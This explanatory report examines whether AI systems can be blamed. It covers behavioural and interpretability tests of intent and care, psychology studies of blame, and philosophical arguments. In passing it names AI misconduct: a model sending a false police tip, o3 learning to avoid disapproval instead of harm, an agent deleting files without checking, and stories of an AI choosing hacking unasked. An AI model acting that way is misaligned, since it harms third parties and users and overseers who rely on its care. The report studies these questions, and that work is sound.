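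Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a murderer's degree of blameworthiness for a death can be 0. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, intending to kill him, but someone else would certainly have made Jones shoot Smith if he hadn't. Jones scores 0 because Smith would have died either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result but note that such certainty is unrealistic. They treat blameworthiness, causation and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. As this report uses the word, though, Jones is plainly blameworthy, and their figure is closer to a measure of avoidable risk. An engineer could calculate it for a sprinkler system with two settings without assuming that the system cares about anything.

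### Would it have acted otherwise if the outcome were assured?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of intention that doesn't require looking inside the system. An agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome certain to happen anyway. Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which was parked nearby. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

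The test has three steps:

1. Observe what the system does.
2. Change the situation so that the suspected outcome will happen whatever the system does.
3. See whether the system still acts in the same way.

If a system stops acting once it is assured that an outcome will happen anyway, that outcome was at least part of its reason for acting. If it carries on, the outcome was not enough of a reason by itself, but may have been one of several. For example, Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and she might keep giving if only one of these were guaranteed without her donation. To find all her reasons, the tester has to guarantee several outcomes at once.

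Ward and colleagues applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. An AI system had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the system ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its aim. Another system, trained with coins in many places, changed its route to collect them.

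They also tried the test on GPT-4. When they instructed it to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple". In another case, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that it had been trying to get the user to seek help, but not that it cared about the user, because a system that had only learned which advice graders approve of would probably have made the same change.

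The test gave one misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, and had no reason to translate once the user knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, but the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. It is difficult to tell a language model that an outcome is assured without also giving it other information.

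Nobody seems to have applied the test to the false tip sent to the Philadelphia police. Testers could rebuild the page in a closed environment and, in some runs, tell the model that its example task was already complete. If it then left the form unsent, it had probably been sending the form to complete the task. In other runs, they could tell it that the police had already received and believed the same false story. If it still sent the tip, misleading the police was probably not its aim.

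Very simple devices can pass, such as a thermostat that stops heating a room that is certain to stay warm, though few people think a thermostat intends anything. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They think it applies better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent that adapts successfully to many kinds of change, and they leave open how closely language models resemble one. Someone who rejects functionalism will want more than adaptive behaviour, however successful it is.

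### Harm that an agent foresees but does not want

The test excludes side effects by design, so Bob didn't intend to destroy the car even if he knew he would. Criminal law is often stricter. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He has no wish to harm the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. Ashton thinks oblique intent matters particularly for algorithms, because a system that pursues one goal is more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds such side effects to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention.

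Ashton also defines direct intent. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result needn't be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, however, would give him a very low degree of blameworthiness for the death.

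It is hard to tell what a machine aims at. Under Ashton's definition, an agent implicitly aims at a result if it passed over an alternative that it believed was less likely to cause that result. This works for someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Read literally, though, it also means that a surgeon who performs a routine operation with a small risk of death intends her patient's death, since she could have declined to operate. Almost every risk that an agent knowingly took would count as intended harm, and nothing would be left to call recklessness. Ashton recognizes a related danger, that a self-driving car programmed always to choose the action least likely to do harm might never leave the garage.

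Oblique intent avoids this problem by requiring that the harm be nearly certain, but it also depends on whether the agent foresaw that harm. If an AI agent deletes a woman's emails to finish tidying her inbox, we can run it again to find out whether it wanted her to lose them. Finding out whether it knew she would lose emails she needed requires evidence about what it registered when it acted.

### Changing the stakes, the victim and the chance of a grade

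Tests of care can use the same method. An agent that cares about the people its mistakes would hurt should check its work more carefully when a mistake would hurt them more, whether or not anyone will grade the work. The following test is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

The prescription checker can approve an order at once or first open the patient's full record, which takes longer. The testers vary how dangerous the drug is and whether a reviewer will see what the checker did. They then count how often it opens the record.

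| Hypothetical checker | Mild drug, reviewed | Dangerous drug, reviewed | Mild drug, not reviewed | Dangerous drug, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned for patients | 30% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| After approval | 60% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Checking out of habit | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When a reviewer is watching, the concerned checker takes more care with the dangerous drug, and so does the one seeking approval, because reviewers also mind dangerous mistakes more. When nobody is watching, the drug's danger raises the concerned checker's rate by 60 percentage points but does not change the approval-seeking checker's rate. The third checker might well be the safest to employ, at least with mild drugs, but nothing in its record suggests that it responds to what could happen to the patient.

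The testers should also vary who would suffer from a mistake. In some runs it would injure the patient, and in others it would only cost the hospital money. A checker that opened the record just as often to prevent a small fine as to prevent a death would be giving patients little weight. Comparing patients of different ages, or from different parts of the city, could reveal the kind of unequal concern that Babic and Johnson King describe. The testers could also change details that should make no difference, such as the day of the week, as the roadmap for moral competence recommends.

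Researchers have tried parts of this. The o3 experiments varied what the grader wanted, and Zhou and Ackerman varied what a model's success would pay for, which had little effect on the quality of its work. The proposed test would add stakes that are part of the task itself, so the model wouldn't have to believe that a sponsor would pay if it succeeded. It would also measure how often the model checks, which is a more direct measure of negligence than essay quality.

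One advantage of testing machines is that testers can repeat each condition as often as their budget allows. With 50 runs per condition, a difference between 60 and 65 per cent could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 runs per condition, the same difference would be more than three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

A system without any concern for patients could still produce the first row of the table, because training may have taught it to check whenever it reads words such as "fatal" or "child". Testers could make this explanation less likely by leaving out such words, so that the system had to infer the danger, for instance from a body weight of 11 kilograms and a drug that is safe only for adults. If its checking still tracked the danger across many unfamiliar cases, it would be harder to attribute the checking to a habit triggered by something other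 than the danger itself.

The checker may also not believe that nobody is watching. A model that suspects a test will behave as if someone were grading it, and telling it that there is no reviewer may make it more suspicious. Højmark and colleagues used training to give their models beliefs for this reason. A hospital could instead compare shifts it actually reviews with shifts it doesn't, provided the checker could tell which was which and the test put no patients at risk.

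A low rate of checking is ambiguous too. The forgetful father would have turned back at once if someone had mentioned his baby, and his lapse didn't show that he cared too little. Similarly, if the checker misses a danger in a long record but responds as soon as the danger appears at the top of the page, it may care but sometimes slip. To accuse it of indifference, the testers would need to show that it approves orders quickly even when the danger is easy to see. They could then add the missing concern, by instruction or further training, and see whether the checking improved. The result would also help to show whether the nearby-worlds condition holds.

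All this fits the desire account of caring best. An emotional account would also require testers to look for lasting effects on the checker after a patient comes to harm, and Frankfurt's would require them to find out whether the checker tries to keep its concern when someone offers to remove it. If caring requires feeling, no pattern in the records the checker opens will be enough to show that it cares.

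### Was the risk registered and then discounted?

The trial judge in the English murder case *R v Moloney* told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intention. Ashton contrasts this with an algorithm, which investigators can look inside if they have access to it. If a program calculates the probability of each result before it acts, they can read its estimate of the risk. Ashton adds that many learning systems don't explicitly predict the results of their actions. Language models present a similar difficulty, because they contain billions of numbers and no developer has labelled any of them as the probability of a particular result.

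Researchers can still look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a risk. For the false tip, they might proceed like this:

1. Give the model many pages with live forms and many with practice forms, and record its internal activity.
2. Find a pattern that reliably distinguishes the live forms from the practice ones.
3. Look for that pattern when the model reads the police page.
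4. Strengthen or weaken the pattern artificially, and see whether the model still sends the form.

This test is also a proposal, since no published account of the incident describes one like it. If the pattern is absent on the police page, the model probably never represented the form as live, and the remaining question is whether it could have. If the pattern is present but changing it makes no difference, the information was in the model but did not affect its behavior. The last step is needed to detect this second case.

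Suppose instead that the pattern is present but weak, and that strengthening it makes the model stop. The risk then had some influence, but too little. This would be the closest thing in a machine to King's suppressed risks, and researchers could observe it, whereas King admits that it is hard to find out what a person's mind has screened out. Before concluding that the model gave the risk low priority, researchers would still have to rule out more mundane explanations, such as the sign that the form was live being in the middle of a long page.

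Registering a risk is also different from being aware of it. To call the model reckless, we would want it to be able to use the pattern for other purposes too, such as mentioning the risk when asked, taking it into account in its plans and warning someone else about it.

A model's written reasoning might seem to be an easier place to look, but it can leave out what influenced the model's choice.

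Some researchers are trying to build tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. If such a tool produced "the police may read this" from the activity just before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip, that would suggest recklessness. But the tool might have produced a plausible sentence about the page regardless of what was happening in the model. To check, investigators could find the activity that produced the sentence, change it, and see whether the model still sent the form. If a model's internal numbers are secret, only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can do this.

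## Do people blame AI systems, and does blaming them serve a purpose?

Most people who blame an AI system do so after hearing what it did, without testing it. Psychologists study these reactions by giving people short stories about machines that cause harm and changing one detail at a time.

### A robot in a potato field

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 American adults about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware that a new fertiliser has a 20 per cent chance of polluting the local groundwater, and uses it anyway. In half the stories nobody is harmed, and in the other half many people fall seriously ill.

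The robot also comes in three versions. The simplest has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The middle version has all these concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel (an ability psychologists call theory of mind). The most advanced version also has something like emotions, and learns "distress", for example, from having a low battery.

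Kneer and Stuart measured recklessness by asking participants how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew the fertiliser would put people's health at risk. Participants rated the simplest version of the robot much lower than the other two on both recklessness and blame, but did not clearly distinguish the middle version from the one with emotions. They thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong for all three versions, so they seem to believe that a simple robot can act wrongly without being much to blame.

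Kneer and Stuart conclude that people will blame a machine only if it has a theory of mind. But the middle robot has several advantages over the simplest one, and the study can't show which of them mattered. It is also hard to see how a robot with no concept of pollution could be aware of a 20 per cent chance of it. Participants may have resolved this contradiction by deciding that the robot didn't really know about the risk.

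People also thought that Shill & Co. knew more about the danger, and acted more wrongly, when it used the simplest robot. Blame for the company followed the same pattern, but the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart take this as a sign that people shift blame from a machine's owner to the machine as it becomes more sophisticated. A simpler explanation is that leaving fields to a robot that doesn't know what pollution is seems careless in itself, so people may blame the company more for that even if they don't shift blame to more sophisticated robots.

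A companion experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) described Jarvis to 513 participants as a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot. This time the fertiliser was certain to pollute the water, and Jarvis either knew this or didn't. For all three kinds of agent, Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. People said that the robot "knew" about as readily as they said that the human employee did, even when the survey offered a weaker phrase on the same screen, such as that the robot "had information".

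In most versions of the story, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the man or the company. When the robot knew about the pollution, they also blamed it less if people fell ill than if heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. This explanation is plausible, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047) and may not replicate.

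Neither experiment tests negligence. The ignorant Jarvis in the second study doesn't know about the pollution, and the story doesn't mention whether he could have found out.

### When a person is also involved

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies using stories about an AI system and a person whose combined actions lead to the hacking of bank accounts. In the misuse stories, a criminal gives the orders. In others, the AI chooses a criminal method that nobody asked for. British and American participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

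| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A user orders the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| A user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek money, and hacks | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders a person to make money by hacking | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 25 | 94 |

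When nobody had ordered the hacking, participants mostly blamed whoever chose to do it. When the human or the AI ordered the other to hack, they mostly blamed the human, whether the human gave the order or followed it. An AI that followed such an order got a blame rating of 47, while a person who did so got 87. Carro and Lagnado think people see the AI as less free to refuse. If so, participants were sensibly applying something like the principle that blame requires control.

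People's blame judgments were less sensible in another study, which described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description cut the user's blame rating from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing and nobody had told participants that their ratings must add up to a fixed total.

People sometimes judge machines more harshly than they judge humans. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a story in which another vehicle suddenly changes lanes and a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. On a scale from 1 to 10, Chinese participants gave an average blame rating of 6.73 if the supermarket's vehicle was driving itself and 5.24 if a person was driving it. GPT-4's ratings were 6.72 and 3.80, and the older GPT-3.5's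 were 6.38 and 5.35. The story was new, so the models can't have been repeating published answers to it.

However, the question in the driverless version was about the driving system "and its manufacturer", so some of the extra blame may have been for the company. In another study, Chu and colleagues asked the models about driverless cars alone. GPT-3.5 rated the car less responsible than a human driver in all four crashes, and GPT-4 did so in two. One reason the models gave was that developers and operators should share the responsibility. These models date from 2023, and current ones may answer differently.

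### What jurors do when they can't blame the machine

Real jurors can't assign fault to an AI system, because American law doesn't treat it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where jurors would assign that fault instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set of four that included a fake kidnapping and the deletion of a business's files.

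The jurors first divided fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again.

In the first round, 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers had taught them to test for lack of care by considering whether a party exercising reasonable care would have acted differently, and some applied this test to the AI. One juror came very close to calling the AI negligent, giving it 65 per cent of the fault for the lost files because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

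Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more inclined to blame the AI system in the story. Two-thirds of all jurors gave the systems they use the lowest possible rating for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. So imagining that machines have feelings doesn't seem to be the main reason people blame them.

Three of the jurors, here called A, B and C, at first gave identical answers about an AI system that had leaked an author's manuscript, but their later answers differed.

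| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their first shares. Those shares came to 85 per cent, and multiplying each by 100/85 gives almost exactly 12, 47 and 41. Juror C increased the author's and the user's shares and reduced the company's. If the loss was $100,000 and the court reduced the author's compensation in line with her own fault, she would receive $90,000 under juror A's division and $75,000 under juror C's.

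Jurors moved some of the AI's fault to the user or the victim in 73 per cent of the 97 judgments that had blamed it. Some of those jurors were only keeping the proportions the same, as B did. The shift went beyond that in 27 per cent of the judgments. Some jurors may also just have changed their minds about the case.

### Why this doesn't show that the blame is deserved

All these studies show that many people are willing to blame AI systems. But participants are told the facts that are hardest to establish, such as that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that an AI chose to rob a bank, and then say what follows from them. Philosophers disagree about whether a real system knows or chooses anything, and participants who accept the story haven't investigated that question.

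People also blame machines when they misunderstand what is going on. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a 2012 study in which a robot called Robovie appeared to judge a game, while experimenters controlled it from out of sight. Players had to find seven items, and the researchers made sure that everyone found more, but Robovie always insisted that they had found only five. Many players were visibly annoyed and argued with it, and 65 per cent later held it at least partly accountable, though none of them would have held a vending machine accountable at all.

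Stuart and Kneer accept that blaming a machine doesn't make it a proper target, but they add that the "court of public opinion" often decides whether someone is blameworthy. Public opinion does often decide what happens to someone, but it can be wrong about whether they are to blame. If the whole hospital had blamed Ruth's colleague Paul for the overdose, it would have been wrong, because he was off duty when it happened.

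### What blame could do

Blame might do some good even if nobody deserves it. Smart thought we should ask only whom it would be useful to blame. If he was right, there is no obvious reason to exclude machines. Usefulness also matters to philosophers who think blame is more than a way to influence behavior. Fricker (2016), in *What's the Point of Blame*, argues that we can sometimes vindicate a practice by showing its fundamental purpose, and that a bad purpose may give us a reason to change or abandon the practice.

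In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to machines, leaving aside whether any machine is blameworthy. They consider only systems that represent the world, have goals and act on them. They argue that we have a reason to blame such systems if blaming them would do enough of the good things that blaming people does, though other reasons might outweigh it. They understand blame broadly, to include open anger, silent resentment and calmly removing someone from a list of friends.

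Their main example is a self-driving car that gives more weight to getting its passengers home quickly than to the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who blames the car is protesting that nobody should treat people on foot like this. The car may not understand her, but protest is often meant for other people. We can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it, or against slaveholders who died long ago.

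The comparison is not quite fair, because the slaveholders could have understood the protest when they were alive, which is part of why we condemn them. If only the effect on bystanders mattered, protesting against a rockfall would make sense. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the car, unlike a rock, has priorities, and they are bad. But a company presumably chose those priorities or failed to correct them, and the pedestrian could protest to the company instead.

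Blame also signals what the blamer stands for. Suppose a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who reacts angrily shows that she rejects racism and sides with the people it ignored. Altehenger and Menges expect such signals to become more important as machines take over work that people also do. They draw on David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas, who think the signals are informative because blame is nearly automatic and so hard to fake. One might add that rebuking a robot takes little nerve. A human waiter can answer back or complain to his manager, so rebuking him probably reveals more about the diner.

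Blame can start a moral conversation too. If a friend tells a cruel joke about me and I blame her for it, she can explain herself, apologise and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought it implausible that AI systems of the time could take part in such a conversation, because they couldn't explain or justify their decisions. Today's chatbots will discuss their conduct at length, but what they write may have little to do with what caused it. Altehenger and Menges's argument doesn't depend on AI systems taking part, because people can have the conversation with each other. When neighbours argue about whether the car was wrong to put speed first, they may become more careful drivers themselves.

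Blame would be more directly useful if it changed the machine. A human supervisor could collect complaints and adjust the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges point out that a well-designed machine wouldn't get defensive or blame someone else in return. But Stuart and Kneer warn that if people really do blame robots less when the robots' actions hurt someone, a robot that learned from blame might prefer the more harmful option. The experiments on o3 also suggest that a system trained on people's disapproval may learn to avoid disapproval rather than harm.

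The last function of blame, taken from Scanlon's account, is to adjust our relationship with whoever has let us down. Altehenger and Menges use the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens drew up the staff plan carelessly, his employer might give the job to someone else. If an AI system in the same job neglected the staff plan to hunt for bargains online, its users would similarly stop relying on it.

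This may stretch the idea of blame too far. I also stop relying on a car when its brakes fail, but I don't blame the car. If there is a difference, it must be that the software had priorities and got them wrong. The argument therefore depends on whether machines really have desires, just as the argument about Tesber did.

Altehenger and Menges think that blaming machines can serve every function of blame except retribution. Blame normally hurts, and they doubt that it could hurt a machine. They are glad to give up retribution because they don't believe there is anything good in making guilty people suffer.

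### Useful blame and fitting blame

Blaming the self-driving car could be useful even if the car doesn't merit blame, just as an employee may have an excellent reason to laugh at his manager's joke even though it isn't funny. Altehenger and Menges recognise this difference between useful and merited blame, and say that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy.

They argue that the difference matters less for machines. Blaming an innocent person is wrong largely because it is unfair or undeserved, and it is unfair because blame hurts. If blame can't hurt a machine, this objection disappears, and we might be justified in blaming a machine that isn't blameworthy.

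In August 2024 Bradford Cokelet devoted an episode of a philosophy podcast, *Should We Blame AI?*, to their paper and the arguments against it, with the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi as guest. Hieronymi's theory of blame, which she developed for people, suggests one such argument. In *The Force and Fairness of Blame* (2004), she agrees that blame has a characteristic force but doubts that this force makes it unfair to blame a wrongdoer who, for instance, couldn't have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes blame to be a judgment that someone has shown ill will. This judgment has force because we care a great deal about what other people think of our will.

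If blame is a judgment, we should first ask whether it is true. Falsely judging that the car showed ill will is a mistake even if it harms nobody and makes pedestrians feel better. The benefits of blaming the car are at most reasons to act as if one believed it had ill will. They are not reasons to believe it, just as the benefits of optimism are not reasons to believe that tomorrow will be sunny.

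This causes particular trouble for the signalling argument. Blame is a reliable signal because it is hard to fake. Someone who thinks machines can't be blameworthy, but criticises the robot waiter to show where she stands, is faking it. If everyone knew that people blamed machines for show, anger at a machine would reveal very little. Altehenger and Menges could reply that people will often be sincerely angry with machines anyway, as Robovie's players were. The signal would then depend on people continuing to make what may be a mistake.

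The objection is weaker against protest and conversation. The pedestrian can truthfully say that the car's priorities are unacceptable and that people on foot deserve better, without claiming that the car bears anyone ill will. But it is then less clear that she is blaming the car rather than condemning what it does. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, worries that our normally harmless frustration with machines may become a problem as they grow more sophisticated. One reason might be that it becomes harder to tell whether we are condemning what a machine does or resenting the machine.

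### Is it enough to follow the rules?

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) denies that blaming requires anything as demanding as ill will. Like Strawson, Gogoshin starts from how people actually hold each other responsible, but draws a different conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a man who promised to help a friend move house stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, which makes the man less likely to break his word again.

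Gogoshin argues that resentment can condition people to behave well but can't directly make them better at recognising moral reasons. When someone breaks a promise to a friend, the friend's resentment stings, but the sting isn't why breaking the promise was wrong. It would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out or never minded. Gogoshin argues that conditioned good behaviour is the only kind of moral agency our practices reliably detect or produce. On this view, a robot that dependably followed moral rules would have it too, so it would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community. It would still lack full moral autonomy, which Gogoshin thinks requires more than blame can teach.

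Adding a condition for membership in the moral community, such as the ability to feel, could avoid this result. But Gogoshin warns that a more demanding definition of responsibility would probably exclude many people who now belong. The warning has some merit, since a pharmacist who checks his labels only because he fears losing his licence is still a member, and his customers cannot know his motives.

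Even so, our practices seem to respond to more than behaviour. In Stuart and Kneer's experiment, people blamed Jarvis much more if he knew what the fertiliser would do, even though he used the same fertiliser with the same results. We also stop resenting someone who trod on our foot when we learn that he was pushed. Gogoshin can fairly reply that we infer other people's knowledge and motives from their behaviour, and often get them wrong. But we still care about what we infer, just as a doctor who infers an infection from a rash cares about the infection. Gogoshin's case is stronger on what blame can teach than on what it responds to.

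### Punishing a machine

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who has written about military robots, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The essay in The Gradient sets out the objection to autonomous weapons that follows:

1. In war, it is unjust not to punish agents who commit grave wrongs.
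2. If we send robots to war, nobody will deserve punishment for the harm they cause.
3. So it is unjust to send robots to war.

The Gradient rejects the second step, arguing that some future robots could themselves be blameworthy. A military robot would have to learn from human criticism to be useful among people. The essay calls the mechanism "machine guilt", a state that represents an action as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its evaluation of similar actions. This state doesn't have to be painful. Suppose the aircraft bombed the soldiers because friendly troops had recently accepted a surrender that turned out to be a trap. With machine guilt, it could learn from its commanders' condemnation that the earlier trap didn't justify the bombing.

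Whether we should punish such a robot depends, according to the essay, on why we punish people. If the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, punishing a robot that can't suffer doesn't achieve it. Deterrence doesn't work well either, since, as Stuart and Kneer remark, unplugging a guilty robot in public wouldn't warn other robots. Reform is the most promising purpose for a robot with machine guilt, but engineers could reform it by correcting it, without punishing it. Taking it out of service would protect people, as recalling cars with faulty brakes does, but we don't usually think of a recall as punishment.

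John Danaher worries that when a robot does something terrible, people will want retribution, feel that punishing a machine is pointless, and look for a scapegoat, perhaps a programmer who did nothing wrong. The Gradient answers that people readily see robots as agents, so punishing one might satisfy them. But that would protect a guilty programmer as much as an innocent one. Danaher mentions another solution, making officers strictly liable for any improper harm done by the robots they order into use. Victims could then hold someone to account whether or not the robot deserved punishment.

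### Does blaming the machine protect the company?

The most common objection to blaming machines is that it helps the people who made them avoid responsibility. IAI's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* warns that the more we humanise AI systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to do this. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, would prefer customers to blame the chatbot rather than the company.

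Altehenger and Menges call this a valid worry and make three replies. First, their argument gives only one reason to blame AI systems, and other reasons may outweigh it, so it may sometimes be best to blame only the company. Second, in some cases no human is to blame, so blaming the AI system shields nobody. Third, it is sometimes important to respond on the spot, as when the robot waiter ignores a customer and its designers are nowhere near.

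A more general reply is that blaming one party needn't leave less blame for the others. If one burglar breaks a window while another keeps watch, we can blame each of them fully. One of Carro and Lagnado's studies suggests that people can think this way about AI. They added a developer who had failed to test the system for security problems before releasing it. Participants judged that the developer had done about as much as the AI to cause the theft, although the AI had carried it out. Their judgments of the AI hardly changed, but their ratings of the user fell.

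Refusing to blame an AI system doesn't guarantee that the company gets the blame. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI as a possible target of blame, much of its share shifted to users and victims. They propose that when several parties have deployed or used an AI system carelessly, the victim should be able to recover everything she is owed from any one of them. That would help her when jurors shift fault to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to her.

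Blame is most like a fixed total in law, because jurors have to assign percentages of fault that add up to 100. If legislators let jurors assign a share to an AI, which has no money, someone else would have to pay that share or the victim would lose it. This is a good reason to leave AI systems out of the calculation of damages, even if people still blame them in conversation.

Dividing blame also requires knowing what each party did. Carro and Lagnado's participants read exactly which tests the developer had skipped. The public seldom gets such a clear account, and people who are satisfied with "the AI did it" have less reason to ask for one.
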